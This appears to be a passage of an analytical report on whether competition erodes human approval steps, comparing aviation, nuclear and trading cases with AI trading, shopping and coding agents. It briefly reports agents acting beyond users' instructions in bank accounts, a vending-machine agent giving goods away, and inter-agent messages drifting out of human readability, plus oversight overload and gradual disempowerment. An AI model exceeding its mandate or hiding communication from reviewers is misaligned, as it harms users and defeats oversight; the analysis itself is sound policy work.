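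Meltdown risk is different because nobody can measure it directly and owners would bear only part of the harm. In 2010 each owner had to buy $375 million of private insurance, and after an accident the industry would pay about $112 million per reactor into a shared pool. With 104 reactors operating, the pool would total about $11.6 billion, and the federal government would be responsible for anything beyond that. Hausman warns that her result may also not hold for plants close to shutting down, whose owners have little future profit to protect, or where regulation is weaker.

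The most important caveat here is that throughout the period, every plant in the study, sold or unsold, needed a licensed operator's consent before anyone operated equipment that affected the reactor's power. The comparison is therefore evidence about competition under a fixed approval rule. It cannot show what the new owners would have done if they had been free to drop it.

In Britain, competition even led to a new approval step. The NRC review describes how nuclear companies there cut staff heavily after privatisation and relied more on contractors. The safety inspectorate responded by adding a licence condition that requires companies to get its approval before making organisational changes that could affect safety. American railway regulators did something similar for mergers.

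### Six conditions

Since these studies do not observe approval steps, the question has to go back to the individual cases. Together with the earlier theory, they suggest six conditions that should make competition more likely to remove a step:

1. Waiting for a person is costly.
2. Rivals can drop the step and take business from firms that keep it.
3. Much of the loss from an error falls on others.
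4. Failures are rare, or hard to trace to the missing step.
5. An automated check is at hand and seems good enough.
6. No body that can bind all rivals defends the step.

The table applies these conditions to six cases from aviation, nuclear power and trading. "Yes" means the condition held, which should make losing the step more likely. The row on rivals leaves out any rules that stop them, which the last row covers.

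| | Exchange floor | Unchecked market access | MCAS | Second pilot | Reactor operator | Pre-trade checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What happened to the step** | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept | Kept | Restored |
| Waiting is costly | Yes | Yes | No, but training was | No, but wages are | No, but wages are | Yes |
| Rivals can take business | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Hardly | Yes |
| Loss falls on others | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a disaster | Partly |
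| Failures rare or hard to trace | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated check seems good enough | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| No binding body defends it | Yes | Yes | In effect | No | No | No |

Only two of these, the exchange specialist's and the reactor operator's, are human approval steps in the strict sense. The second pilot is a cross-check, and the broker's checks were already mostly automated. MCAS was new, so Boeing had no approval step to remove, but the company left pilots without the knowledge and the control-column cut-out they could have used to stop the system. The table therefore covers safeguards more broadly and provides less evidence about human approval than its six columns suggest.

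### Which conditions separate the cases

In every column, it is at least partly true that failures were rare and that other people stood to bear some of the loss, so these two conditions cannot explain why some approval steps survived. Both may still be necessary for competition to do harm. The model predicts that if errors were frequent and firms bore the full loss from every error, they would keep any step worth having, whether or not a rule required it.

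The cost of waiting differs between trading and the other two industries, aviation and nuclear power, but it does not predict which approval steps were lost. A microsecond was worth as much to a fast trader after the SEC required pre-trade checks as before. If the cost includes wages and training as well as delay, approval steps were costly in all six cases, whether they were lost or kept.

The availability of an automated substitute is a poor guide to whether a human approval step will be removed. The exchange floor had a substitute, but unchecked market access spread even though nothing replaced the broker's checks. With MCAS, Boeing relied on pilots to catch the software's errors, rather than on software to replace a human check. Firms can evidently drop a safeguard without an adequate replacement, so it is unsafe to assume they will wait until an automated check is ready.

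The threat from rivals explains these cases better. It was real in all three cases where the approval step was lost and weak in both cases where it survived. A nuclear plant already sells everything it can produce because it is cheap to run, so an owner who employed fewer operators would earn more per hour but would not take customers from other plants. It is unclear whether airlines would save any money by flying with one pilot during cruise. The exception is pre-trade checks, which came back even though brokers could still have won business by leaving them out.

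Only the last condition separates all the cases. A body with authority over every competitor protected the second pilot, the reactor operator and the pre-trade checks. No such body effectively protected the specialist, the broker's checks before 2010, or the pilots' ability to stop MCAS. The clearest comparison is between market access before and after the SEC required pre-trade checks, because the traders, the technology and the value of speed were much the same in both periods. The SEC proposed that rule in January 2010, months before the flash crash, so it was not simply reacting to a disaster.

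This fit is partly circular, because rating a regulator as "defending" a step comes close to restating that the step survived. In all six cases, a regulator had power over all the competitors. The SEC could have protected the specialist but chose to protect only automated prices, and the FAA could have refused to certify MCAS.

A less circular version is based on who had to prove what before a step could be removed. EASA, the NRC and the FAA required firms that wanted smaller crews to show that smaller crews were safe. NuScale and the makers of two-pilot jets did so, but supporters of single-pilot cruise flight have not. A burden of proof therefore does not always preserve a step, but it forces somebody to examine the step's value before it is removed. Brokers who let clients bypass the brokers' own checks had no such burden. Boeing had one for the MAX, but it also controlled much of the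 evidence.

Regulation does not explain every approval step that survives competition. Fund managers, who are not in the table, still approve large sales themselves, although no regulator makes every fund do this. An approval step can survive without anyone protecting it when waiting does little harm, as is the case for these managers.

Approval steps can also disappear without competition. ICAO told pilots to follow TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, over a controller's instructions, and the US Air Force gave its F-16s automatic ground collision avoidance. Neither decision stood to win one firm customers from another. In both cases, a person had too little time to decide.

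### Did technology or rules do it instead?

Approval steps may disappear simply because machines get better. The removal of the flight engineer fits this explanation well, and so does the move from floor to computer trading at some stock exchanges. Paris and Milan made this move in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when neither had an electronic rival at home, although London was drawing away some of their business.

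But better technology does not fully explain the loss of approval steps, because some steps last for decades after a good substitute arrives. Toronto's stock exchange began matching orders by computer in 1977, but New York kept the specialist at the centre of ordinary trades for almost thirty years longer. French reactors have followed the grid automatically for decades, while conventional American plants are still not allowed to. In these cases technology made removal possible, but something else determined when it happened. Better technology also cannot explain unchecked access, where firms gave up a working automated check, or MCAS, which was given a more careful design only after two crashes.

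The other explanation is that regulation rather than competition drove the change. It is most persuasive for the New York Stock Exchange floor, because of Regulation NMS, but electronic rivals were pushing the exchange in the same direction. The rule also dealt with a problem that competition had created, since buyers on fast markets had to wait for a slow one. Separating the two influences would require an exchange that faced only one of them.

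Unchecked access is better evidence for competition. No regulation told brokers to let clients skip their checks, and it took one to stop them.

In the MCAS case, Boeing and Airbus competed over pilot training because regulators decide how much training pilots need when they change aircraft. This competition gave Boeing more reason to hide details of MCAS that could have led regulators to require more training.

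Part 53 supports the rules explanation most clearly. Developers may have influenced the NRC, but no firm removed the operator's consent first and forced the others to follow, as happens in the brokers' game.

Even a regulated monopoly can have a commercial reason to replace people with machines. Hausman describes a model that Averch and Johnson published in 1962, in which a regulator lets a utility earn a fixed return on its equipment. If that return is higher than the cost of borrowing, the utility profits from buying more equipment than it needs and using less labour. Such a firm might automate an approval step even without competitors. Hausman thinks the effect has little relevance to how existing reactors run, but it could matter when a company chooses a new design.

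### What six cases can support

With so few cases, a perfect match is weak evidence. If a coin toss decided every "yes" and "no" in the table, the chance that one particular condition would match all six outcomes would be 1 in 64, and the chance that at least one of the six conditions would do so would be about 1 in 11. This calculation treats the cases as independent, although unchecked access and pre-trade checks come from the same market a few years apart. It also assumes that whoever filled in the table did not know the outcomes. The "in effect" in the MCAS column is a generous rating of the kind hindsight encourages, and without it no condition would fit every case.

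Hindsight affects the choice of cases as well. Investigators wrote about MCAS because two aircraft crashed, and EASA paid for research on the second pilot because manufacturers wanted to change the rule. Nobody holds an inquiry when a warehouse or an insurer stops asking a supervisor to approve each transaction and nothing goes wrong, so removing approval steps looks more dangerous than it is. Firms that keep a useful step without being told to are just as hard to find, which makes regulators look more necessary than they are.

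A fairer test would choose a set of approval steps before anyone knew which ones firms would remove, then follow them as some firms faced competition earlier than others. Part 53 may eventually allow such a test, because it lets developers propose their own staffing, and some American plants sell at market prices while states set the prices of others. If competition removes approval steps, owners who sell at market prices should request smaller crews and more automatic control than regulated utilities with the same reactor design. If both groups request the same thing, technology or the rule itself is the more likely explanation. However, no plants have yet been built under Part 53, and states that regulate prices may attract more cautious owners, which could also make the two groups' requests differ.

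## Which approval steps have AI agents in markets already lost?

In 2026 several large brokers and crypto exchanges opened their customers' accounts to AI agents. Until then, an ordinary investor usually approved each purchase by placing the order herself. At the firms described here, an investor who uses an agent can still approve each order but doesn't have to. The firms mostly either require approval unless the customer opts out, or leave it to the agent to ask. The number of customers who have stopped approving orders is unknown, so the best evidence about users comes from coding agents.

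### From instruction to trade

Many of these products use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents work with outside services. The broker offers a set of tools, which are commands the agent can send, and the agent chooses among them. Robinhood, an American broker with about 29 million customers, lets them connect outside agents such as Claude or ChatGPT. A trade then goes through these steps:

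1. The customer connects her agent and opens a separate account for it. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all her accounts but can trade only in the separate one.
2. She moves money into that account, which sets a limit on what the agent can spend.
3. She gives an instruction. It may cover a single trade, such as buying $200 of Ford shares, or a whole series, such as buying $100 of a share every time it falls 2 per cent in a day.
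4. The agent looks up prices and can simulate the order to see whether it triggers any warnings.
5. The agent shows her the order and waits for her agreement, unless she has told it not to ask.
6. The agent sends the order.
7. Robinhood notifies her by phone. The agent can still cancel any part of the order that has not been filled.

Without the fifth step, the trade is at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the customer learns of it afterwards. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* describes separate tools for simulating an order and placing one. Robinhood warns there that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has asked it to.

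A broker can hold an order until the customer approves it, or it can rely on the agent to ask her in its chat window, which is less dependable. Coinbase, the American crypto exchange, tested agents connected to its service and found that Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation, while ChatGPT placed the order immediately. The desktop version of Claude refused most of the orders that the web version placed. Coinbase also mentions confirmation cards for orders in ChatGPT, so the same agent may ask for confirmation in one kind of connection but not in another.

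An approval step in a chat window can disappear when an AI company updates its model, even if the customer and the exchange change nothing. Weaker models sometimes pick the wrong product, so Coinbase advises customers to tell them to ask before ordering. But the model may misread that instruction too.

### What brokers and exchanges required

When Robinhood (2026) first opened its platform to outside agents in May, it told customers that agents might place orders without their input on each one. It promised previews "when appropriate" and a notification after each trade. It also launched a credit card for agents. Customers set the card's spending limit and can opt in to approving every purchase.

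In September Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its own app, for people with no technical knowledge. These agents ask the customer to approve each trade, but she can turn this setting off at any time. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes approval as opt-in, but according to the company's announcement and product page, it is on by default. The difference matters because many people never change a default.

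Robinhood therefore gave the general public a stronger approval step than it had given technical users four months earlier. This is the opposite of what we would expect if competition simply removed approval steps. By mid-November, according to the comparison site Finder, Robinhood was still extending trade approvals to outside agents, and not all customers had them.

However, Robinhood advertises a feature called Loops that would give customers a reason to switch approval off. Loops are standing instructions that an agent would carry out around the clock. With approval on, an overnight strategy would have to wait until the customer woke up. At the end of October, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* still listed the feature as coming soon.

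Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the app's agent before its release, illustrates how an agent could trade without approvals. Testers could set up automated tasks that ran as often as once a minute. With approvals off, a task could keep trading until the tester paused or deleted it. Switching approvals back on stopped new orders but did not cancel any that Robinhood had already received.

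The testers also accepted that they might not see prices, warnings or legal disclosures that normally appear before a trade. Customers usually read these on the approval screen, so switching it off removes that information as well as the chance to decide. The public terms may differ.

When Coinbase launched its agent service in June, it let an agent use either a separate portfolio or the customer's main account, and promised to add a maximum trade size later. It added the limits on 11 November, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). A customer can now cap each order and the total over 24 hours. Coinbase enforces these caps on its own servers, so an agent cannot override them.

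The caps apply only if a customer sets them. Even then, an order to buy at the market price can cost more than Coinbase's estimate, and the caps do not cover closing a position or converting one currency into another.

The November changes also added an approval step. With "auto-stop", the customer sets a loss limit as a percentage, and if her portfolio falls that far, the agent stops placing trades until she switches trading back on in the app. She is more likely to think about this rare request than about a routine order, but it comes after the loss, and only if she set a limit beforehand.

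Binance, the largest crypto exchange, followed in August with a platform called Agent OS. According to Realtid, a Swedish business site, customers give an agent its own sub-account, and by default the agent cannot withdraw money from it. Binance sets no limit on what an agent may trade or lose, so in effect it can lose only what is in the sub-account. Jeff Li, a product executive at Binance, said the exchange cannot see the reasoning behind an agent's decisions, which makes it hard to tell whether someone has manipulated the agent.

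The table compares the products as they stood in late 2026.

| Product | Does each order wait for the customer? | Can she change this? | Limits | Who bears the losses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood's in-app agent | Yes, by default | Yes, at any time | Money in the separate account, and limits she sets | Customer |
| Outside agent at Robinhood | Only if the agent asks or she has the new approval setting | Yes, through the setting or her instructions | Money in the separate account | Customer |
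| Robinhood's card for agents | Only if she opts in | Yes | Spending limit she sets | Robinhood offers help with disputes |
| Coinbase | Depends on the agent | Partly, through her instructions | Optional caps per order and per 24 hours | Customer |
| Binance | The agent can trade by itself | She controls the agent's access | Money in the sub-account | In practice, the customer |

Other firms offer similar connections. Roberts names eToro and Public, and Realtid names Kraken and OKX. These products appeared quickly, which suggests that firms are watching one another, but it does not show that any of them weakened an approval step because a rival had.

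When a customer moves $5,000 into a separate account for an AI agent, that one decision replaces her approval of each trade. The agent cannot touch her other savings, so the account helps limit her losses from its mistakes, but it does not control the quality of the trades. The limit may also be weak, because Robinhood's terms for testers allowed accounts that trade with borrowed money, where a customer can lose more than she put in.

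The last column follows what the firms tell their customers. Robinhood holds customers responsible even when the agent acts without asking, as The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* also notes. Coinbase makes the customer "solely responsible for reviewing and authorizing any trades", although its service does not require any review. It is unclear whether courts would agree. Robinhood compares an agent's suggestions to advice from the internet or a friend, according to Roberts, but the agent can also place the order.

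### Buying while the customer is away

An agent that shops for someone may find the right offer when the buyer cannot be reached to approve it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it announced with more than 60 other companies in September 2025, handles this by recording the buyer's authority in "mandates". These are digital documents with cryptographic signatures that let anyone check who signed them and whether they have been altered since.

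If the buyer is present, the agent fills a basket and shows her the items and the total. She then signs a cart mandate for exactly that purchase. Her signature is an approval step in the strict sense. If she will be away, she signs an intent mandate in advance, which can state what she wants, the most she will pay and when the permission expires. The agent may buy once it finds an offer that fits.

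Suppose she authorises the agent to buy two concert tickets by Friday for no more than £200 in total. On Thursday night it buys a pair for £190, but the seats are behind a pillar. The intent mandate proves that she authorised a purchase of this kind, but she never agreed to these seats. She would probably have noticed the problem if the agent had shown her the basket.

An intent mandate therefore serves one purpose of an approval step, assigning responsibility, much better than another, catching errors. In the 2025 version of the protocol, the seller could require the buyer to return and confirm an unclear request. A third document, the payment mandate, shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present. A bank could use this to examine purchases made in the buyer's absence more closely. AP2 sets out how firms can record the buyer's authority, but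 it does not show how often buyers choose to be absent.

In other payment systems, the customer approves a budget. Circle, the company that issues the digital dollar USDC, lets the owner of an agent's wallet cap how much the agent moves per transaction, day, week and month. According to Circle's *Custom policies*, the owner confirms the caps with a one-time code sent by email. The caps do not restrict which blockchain programs the agent deals with, so the owner needs a separate list of permitted programs to do that.

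Coinbase agents can also buy market data for up to 5 USDC (about $5) per payment. The customer may tell her agent to spend no more than $1 in total on research, but Coinbase warns that its servers do not enforce this instruction as a budget for the session. A series of small payments, each within the 5 USDC limit, can therefore exceed what she meant to spend, and completed payments cannot be reversed.

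### Banks restrict outside agents

In October, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were instead taking steps to restrict agents, according to an Axios report cited in TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts*. The banks had encountered agents that entered customers' accounts and seemed to do more than their users had asked. The TechRadar article, an opinion piece, reports no confirmed epidemic of agents emptying savings accounts, so the banks appear to be responding mainly to the risk of this happening.

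Their position differs from Robinhood's, because a broker that builds a connection for agents can confine them to one account and a fixed set of tools. If a customer gives an agent her bank password, the agent may be able to do anything she can, including sending money to strangers, and the bank may not know that a machine is logged in. If such agents are kept out, customers must make each payment themselves.

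The restrictions may also serve the banks' interests. A bank may fear having to refund disputed payments, and it loses contact with customers who manage their money through someone else's software. The banks could later offer their own agents or admit outside agents through a controlled connection. The October restrictions therefore show that large firms can resist outside agents for a time, but not that they have decided to keep requiring a person to approve every payment.

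### What users of coding agents chose

Coding agents provide the best measurements of what people do when they can switch approval off. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its models, including sessions of Claude Code, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. New users used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, *Measuring agent autonomy*.

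Anthropic described this as a steady accumulation of trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints Anthropic's caution that some users may just be adjusting the product to suit themselves as they get to know it. People who dislike constant prompts may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions if they switch the prompts off, so the figures cannot show how much experience itself changes a user's mind.

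Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is the work the agent does after one message), compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets this as a sign that users learn when oversight is needed. Another explanation is that users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing the next one, while those who have switched approval off can stop it only by interrupting. The rise in interruptions fits a move from approval to general supervision, but it does not show that experienced users catch more mistakes.

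The median turn in the study lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Few users will watch a screen for 45 minutes, though they can check the result of a median turn almost immediately.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user message set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. An AI model classified the decisions, so the percentages are approximate. The study excludes sessions that run without a user present, which make up a substantial share of activity and are the least likely to have each action approved.

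This resembles a fund manager approving a large sale and letting an algorithm handle the individual orders. People who delegate this way may still be paying attention. In the same study, users who knew more about their task set off longer chains of actions than novices, and their sessions succeeded more often. People may reasonably delegate more when they can give precise instructions and judge the result.

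By June 2026, many users had weakened the approval step through settings that allow more than they appear to. Anthropic found that 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval prompt. Five per cent allowed any command. Another 43 per cent allowed a whole programming language, such as Python, which has almost the same effect because a Python program can also delete files or send data. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

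Some of these users may not have realised how much they had allowed. For example, a developer who is tired of approving Python scripts might create a rule that allows them all. She may still think she approves the agent's commands, because it keeps asking about others. Counting only users who choose full automatic approval would therefore understate how much human approval has been lost.

From 14 August, Anthropic then started new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode, where an automated check replaces most approval prompts, unless the user had chosen otherwise. In a 22 October update, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Large corporate customers were to get a warning before the change reached them.

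The change was a loss for careful reviewers, but users who had allowed all Python commands gained a check, because auto mode ignores rules that broad. The agent also goes back to asking the user for approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

Anthropic defended the change partly with its experiment on paid testers, who missed most of the dangerous commands. It also reported that, among company teams that had adopted the product, users of auto mode completed about 25 per cent more pull requests (finished software changes submitted for review). Auto mode may not have caused the whole difference, because more productive developers may have adopted it sooner. But a manager who believes the figure has a reason to stop requiring approvals, particularly if a rival's developers have already stopped using them. OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, also has an automated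 review mode.

Users of coding agents began switching approval off while it was still on by default, and the company cited their behaviour when it changed the default. Robinhood's in-app agent is at an earlier stage, where approval is still on but users can switch it off.

### What nobody has measured in trading

The figures may not carry over from coding to trading. Most of the agent actions in the February study were low-risk and reversible. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their work, so they can often undo a bad change, and they can test a new one before anyone relies on it. A completed share purchase can't be undone in the same way, because the customer can only sell the shares at whatever price the market then offers.

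The users differ too. Claude Code's users are mostly people who work with software, while Robinhood built its in-app agent for anyone, whatever they know about AI. Robinhood's customers may be warier of an agent that spends their savings. In a survey by PYMNTS Intelligence and Thredd, 63 per cent of consumers would let an agent compare credit offers, but only 49 per cent would let it complete and submit an application. But survey answers predict behaviour poorly when people have not yet used the product. Customers may also tolerate a loss in a small separate account, and a trader who fears missing a price has more reason than a programmer to avoid delay.

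Trading firms mostly publish figures on accounts and activity, which don't show whether customers approved the trades. Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts in September. Finder, also using Robinhood's figures, later put the number at about 200,000, with more than $1.6 billion traded in total.

Roberts reports that agents were "transacting" on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day. This widely repeated number is easy to misread, because Robinhood was counting uses of its tools, which include looking up a price or checking a balance. If every use were a one-dollar trade, the agents would pass $1.6 billion in less than two months, so most of the 30 million must be something other than completed trades.

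No broker or exchange seems to have published the share of customers who have switched approval off, the share of orders that agents place without it, or how often customers refuse an order. Even these figures would not show how much of the money traded had a customer's approval. If a customer approves every order above $1,000 and lets the agent handle the rest, most of her orders go unapproved, but the orders she approves may still account for most of the money she trades.

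Robinhood could probably produce these figures for its in-app agent, because approval there is a setting on the customer's account. Coinbase and Binance would find it harder, because when an outside agent asks for confirmation in its own chat window, the exchange receives only the order. That order looks the same whether the customer read it carefully, approved it without reading it or never saw it.

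## Do the same conditions hold for AI agents in markets?

Agent trading and shopping services are too new to show what competition will do to the approval steps they still have. The six conditions drawn from aviation, nuclear power and trading can help predict this, but only two of them, the threat from rivals and the lack of a rule that binds everyone, fitted the past cases well. The table applies all six to three uses of agents. Its entries are judgements, and those for buying between firms rest more on reasoning than on evidence.

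| | Retail trading | Consumer shopping | Buying between firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting is costly | Only for short-term or overnight strategies | Only for scarce goods | Yes in live bidding, no for long contracts |
| Rivals can take business | Yes | Yes | Yes, if supply is short |
| Loss falls on others | Yes, on the broker's customer | Partly | Mostly no |
| Failures rare or hard to trace | Hard to trace | Wrong goods are obvious, high prices are not | Hard to trace |
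| Automated check seems good enough | For size and price | For price | For budgets and quantities |
| No binding body defends it | Yes, though regulators have the power | Yes, though regulators have the power | Yes |

### What waiting costs

Some tasks can wait for a person's approval more easily than others. A shopper can take a minute to check a weekly grocery order without delaying the delivery, but concert tickets may sell out in that time. A long-term investor can usually wait too, but a strategy that trades overnight cannot. In the FCA's *The Mills Review*, Sheldon Mills expects retail finance to move from occasional decisions led by people towards continuous services that people delegate. Such services will more often need approval when the customer isn't there to give it.

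How much a delay matters varies most when firms buy from each other. Suppose a factory needs the last space on a lorry leaving tonight, and three other firms' agents want it too. If the carrier sells to the first acceptable bidder, a factory that waits thirty seconds for a manager's approval will probably lose the space. If the carrier collects bids until five o'clock and takes the highest, the same delay makes no difference. For a contract to supply steel for a year, approval can take days without doing any harm.

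People may remove an approval step even when waiting does little harm, because approving also takes effort. Programmers lose little by pausing for a few seconds, yet many users of Claude Code wrote rules to skip its approval prompts. A shopper who gets fifteen small requests a week may do the same.

### Who gains and who pays

Brokers compete for customers who value convenience, so a broker whose agents trade overnight without approval may win accounts from one whose agents always ask first. By mid-2026, shopping agents had made less progress toward acting without approval. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that consumers and merchants had mainly used agents for recommendations, while people still completed the purchases. She said technology firms, payment systems and merchants were working to automate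 that final step. Merchants have a further reason to want this because some shoppers change their minds when they see the total.

Firms that buy from other firms may compete more directly. If a part is scarce, the company whose agent commits first gets it, and a slower rival may have to stop production.

In the earlier model, the broker decided whether to keep the approval step and bore part of the harm. With a retail trading agent, the broker chooses the default but the customer bears the losses, so the broker has little financial reason to keep a step that customers find annoying. The customer has a reason to keep it, and if she turns it off, she mostly risks her own money. Letting customers turn approval off is therefore easier to defend than having it off by default.

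A shopper whose agent buys the wrong shoes can often return them or dispute the payment, which moves some of the loss to the seller or the bank. A firm whose agent overpays for steel loses its own money, so it has a stronger reason than a retail broker to keep an effective review.

### Tracing mistakes and catching them

Customers who lose money through an AI agent may not quickly switch approval back on, because the agent's bad decisions can be hard to recognise. A shopper will notice if her agent orders the wrong shoes, but she may never learn that it paid £10 too much. An investor would need to see many trades to tell a bad agent from an unlucky one, because luck can make a careless trade profitable or a sensible one lose money.

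Deals between firms are even harder to reconstruct. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is split among the companies that train a model, build a product on it and deploy it. When two firms trade through agents, each may rely on several such companies, and neither firm can see all of the other's records. Reporting by financial firms may improve, at least in Britain. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will also cover significant AI failures and near misses.

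Automated checks can enforce limits on size, price and total spending, but they are much worse at judging whether a purchase makes sense. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a small office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. Anthropic tried again with better models and more oversight, including a second AI agent as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved substantially. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, which a manager approving each purchase would presumably have stopped. A firm that had tested the improved system only in Anthropic's offices might have thought its checks were good enough.

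### Who could make every firm keep the step

Regulators have power over every retail broker, but they have not used it to require customer approval for each order. A broker can meet the American market access rule, for example, without asking the customer anything. In Britain, the FCA told MPs in October that it was not yet seeking new powers over AI, according to Legal 500. Later that month it issued a joint statement with the regulators of competition, data protection and communications. They said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it, and asked firms to consider how users understand and authorise its actions. This puts pressure on firms to design agents carefully but leaves them free to decide which purchases need approval.

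Whether the same conditions hold for agents that deal with other firms' agents depends on where they meet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and agree to its rules. In an open environment, agents meet through public infrastructure with no central authority. A marketplace could require every member to have a person approve large purchases, although members might leave for one that didn't. No operator could impose that requirement on the open internet.

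Live bidding between firms therefore seems most likely to lose approval steps. A firm that waits for approval can lose the whole deal to a rival, and often nobody can hold all the bidders to the same rule, though the buyer still has its own money at stake. Retail trading has regulators who could act, but brokers have less to lose from their customers' mistakes than a buyer has from its own. Shoppers need speed the least, and if they stop approving ordinary purchases, it will probably be for convenience.

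### Would careful firms be outcompeted?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to reduce human control far beyond markets. They argue that as AI gradually replaces human work, people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. In their view, a company that keeps strict human oversight would be at a significant disadvantage against rivals that hand substantial control to AI, and might eventually be unable to compete.

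This conclusion depends on four premises:

1. AI systems will make better and faster business decisions than people.
2. Strict oversight will cost a firm so much speed or quality that rivals take its business.
3. Firms will be unable to oversee AI work closely because it is too fast, large and complex.
4. Regulators will adapt too slowly to impose similar limits on everyone.

Stock trading supports the claim about speed, but trading also became more expensive when software replaced the New York Stock Exchange's specialists, so the faster system was not better in every respect. This partly strengthens the argument, because competition and rules that favoured speed removed the specialists' approval even though it had some value.

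The delay caused by oversight was decisive in races where the fastest firm took the whole profit. It mattered much less for reactor crews and for fund managers' large sales. The claim that strict oversight makes firms uncompetitive is therefore plausible for live bidding but weak for an annual supply contract.

Whether people can keep up depends on what "oversight" means. In stock trading, people mostly stopped approving individual orders but kept authority over the algorithms, even if Knight Capital's managers used that authority badly. Kulveit and colleagues would need to show that competition removes this broader authority too.

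The premise about regulators fits the record worst. Europe kept its two-pilot rule although Airbus wanted to relax it, and the SEC made every broker restore its checks. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies enriched by AI can use their money to change the rules. Boeing's influence over what the FAA knew about MCAS, and the political pressure on American nuclear regulators, show that a regulator's protection can weaken, but not that it usually does.

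Kulveit and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could operate before any firm removes an approval step. If firms expect software to take over a task, they have less reason to train people to do it. The people who approve the software's work then become less capable, which makes replacing them look sensible. Catalini and colleagues' model contains a similar effect.

So far, most British financial firms seem to be keeping people in charge. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2 per cent reported agents with broad autonomy, according to Legal 500. These are firms' own descriptions, and the survey did not cover the whole sector. In February, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*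 (Jakubowski, 2026) had reported industry complaints that established control methods were under strain. Both accounts can be true if firms keep a person in the decision who can no longer examine it properly.

The history of aviation, nuclear power and trading cannot settle the larger claim about humanity's influence, because no earlier machine could do most kinds of human mental work. An AI system that could do this work would remove many of the reasons firms had for keeping people.

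### Too many agents to review

Suppose a company runs 50 purchasing agents, each taking 200 actions a day. If reviewers spend thirty seconds on each of the 10,000 actions, the company needs more than ten of them working eight hours without a break. A single reviewer would have less than three seconds for each action. She could still click "approve" every time, so the company may not notice that she isn't properly checking the actions.

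More reviewers would not solve the whole problem, because some failures are visible only when several agents' actions are viewed together. If five of the company's agents notice that batteries are running low and each orders 1,000, every order looks sensible to the person who approves it, but the company ends up with 4,000 batteries too many. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of agents, from 1,225 pairs among 50 agents to 4,950 among 100.

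An automated check on the total number of batteries would easily catch the error inside one company, but it might not between companies. For example, the supplier's agents might raise prices because orders have risen, while buyers' agents order more because prices are rising. Each firm would see only its own part of the loop. A similar loop between one fund's algorithm and other firms' trades contributed to the 2010 flash crash.

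Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of multi-agent systems. They also warn that messages between agents could drift into forms that people cannot read, which would make even a slow review useless. An organisation can control its own agents, but some failures arise from interactions beyond any single organisation's control. The framework draws together existing research, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the evidence about how such systems fail. It supports the claim that review can be overloaded but does not establish how many agents that takes.

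### When agents make the same mistake

Agents from different firms may also fail together if they use the same model. Suppose ten funds each have an agent with a one-in-a-hundred chance of misreading a central bank's announcement and selling everything. If their errors are independent, usually none or one of them sells by mistake, and the others can buy. If all ten use the same model and read the same text, they might all sell together about once in a hundred announcements, with no buyers among them. The average number of mistaken sales and the error rate in tests of a single agent are the same in both cases, but only the simultaneous sales could crash the market.

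Many firms rely on outside suppliers. In the Bank and FCA survey, third-party systems made up 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) names heavy reliance on a small cluster of outside providers as a source of operational risk. Agents from the same supplier are more likely to make the same mistake, though they can still behave differently because firms give them different instructions and information.

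Breeden's speech addressed this danger. She said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but this could change quickly. If agents responded similarly to the same prompts or triggers, they could make prices swing more violently in an already stressed market, especially if their objectives had drifted from the ones people gave them. Regulators would then have to ask whether the financial system as a whole could observe and contain the agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm used its models competently.

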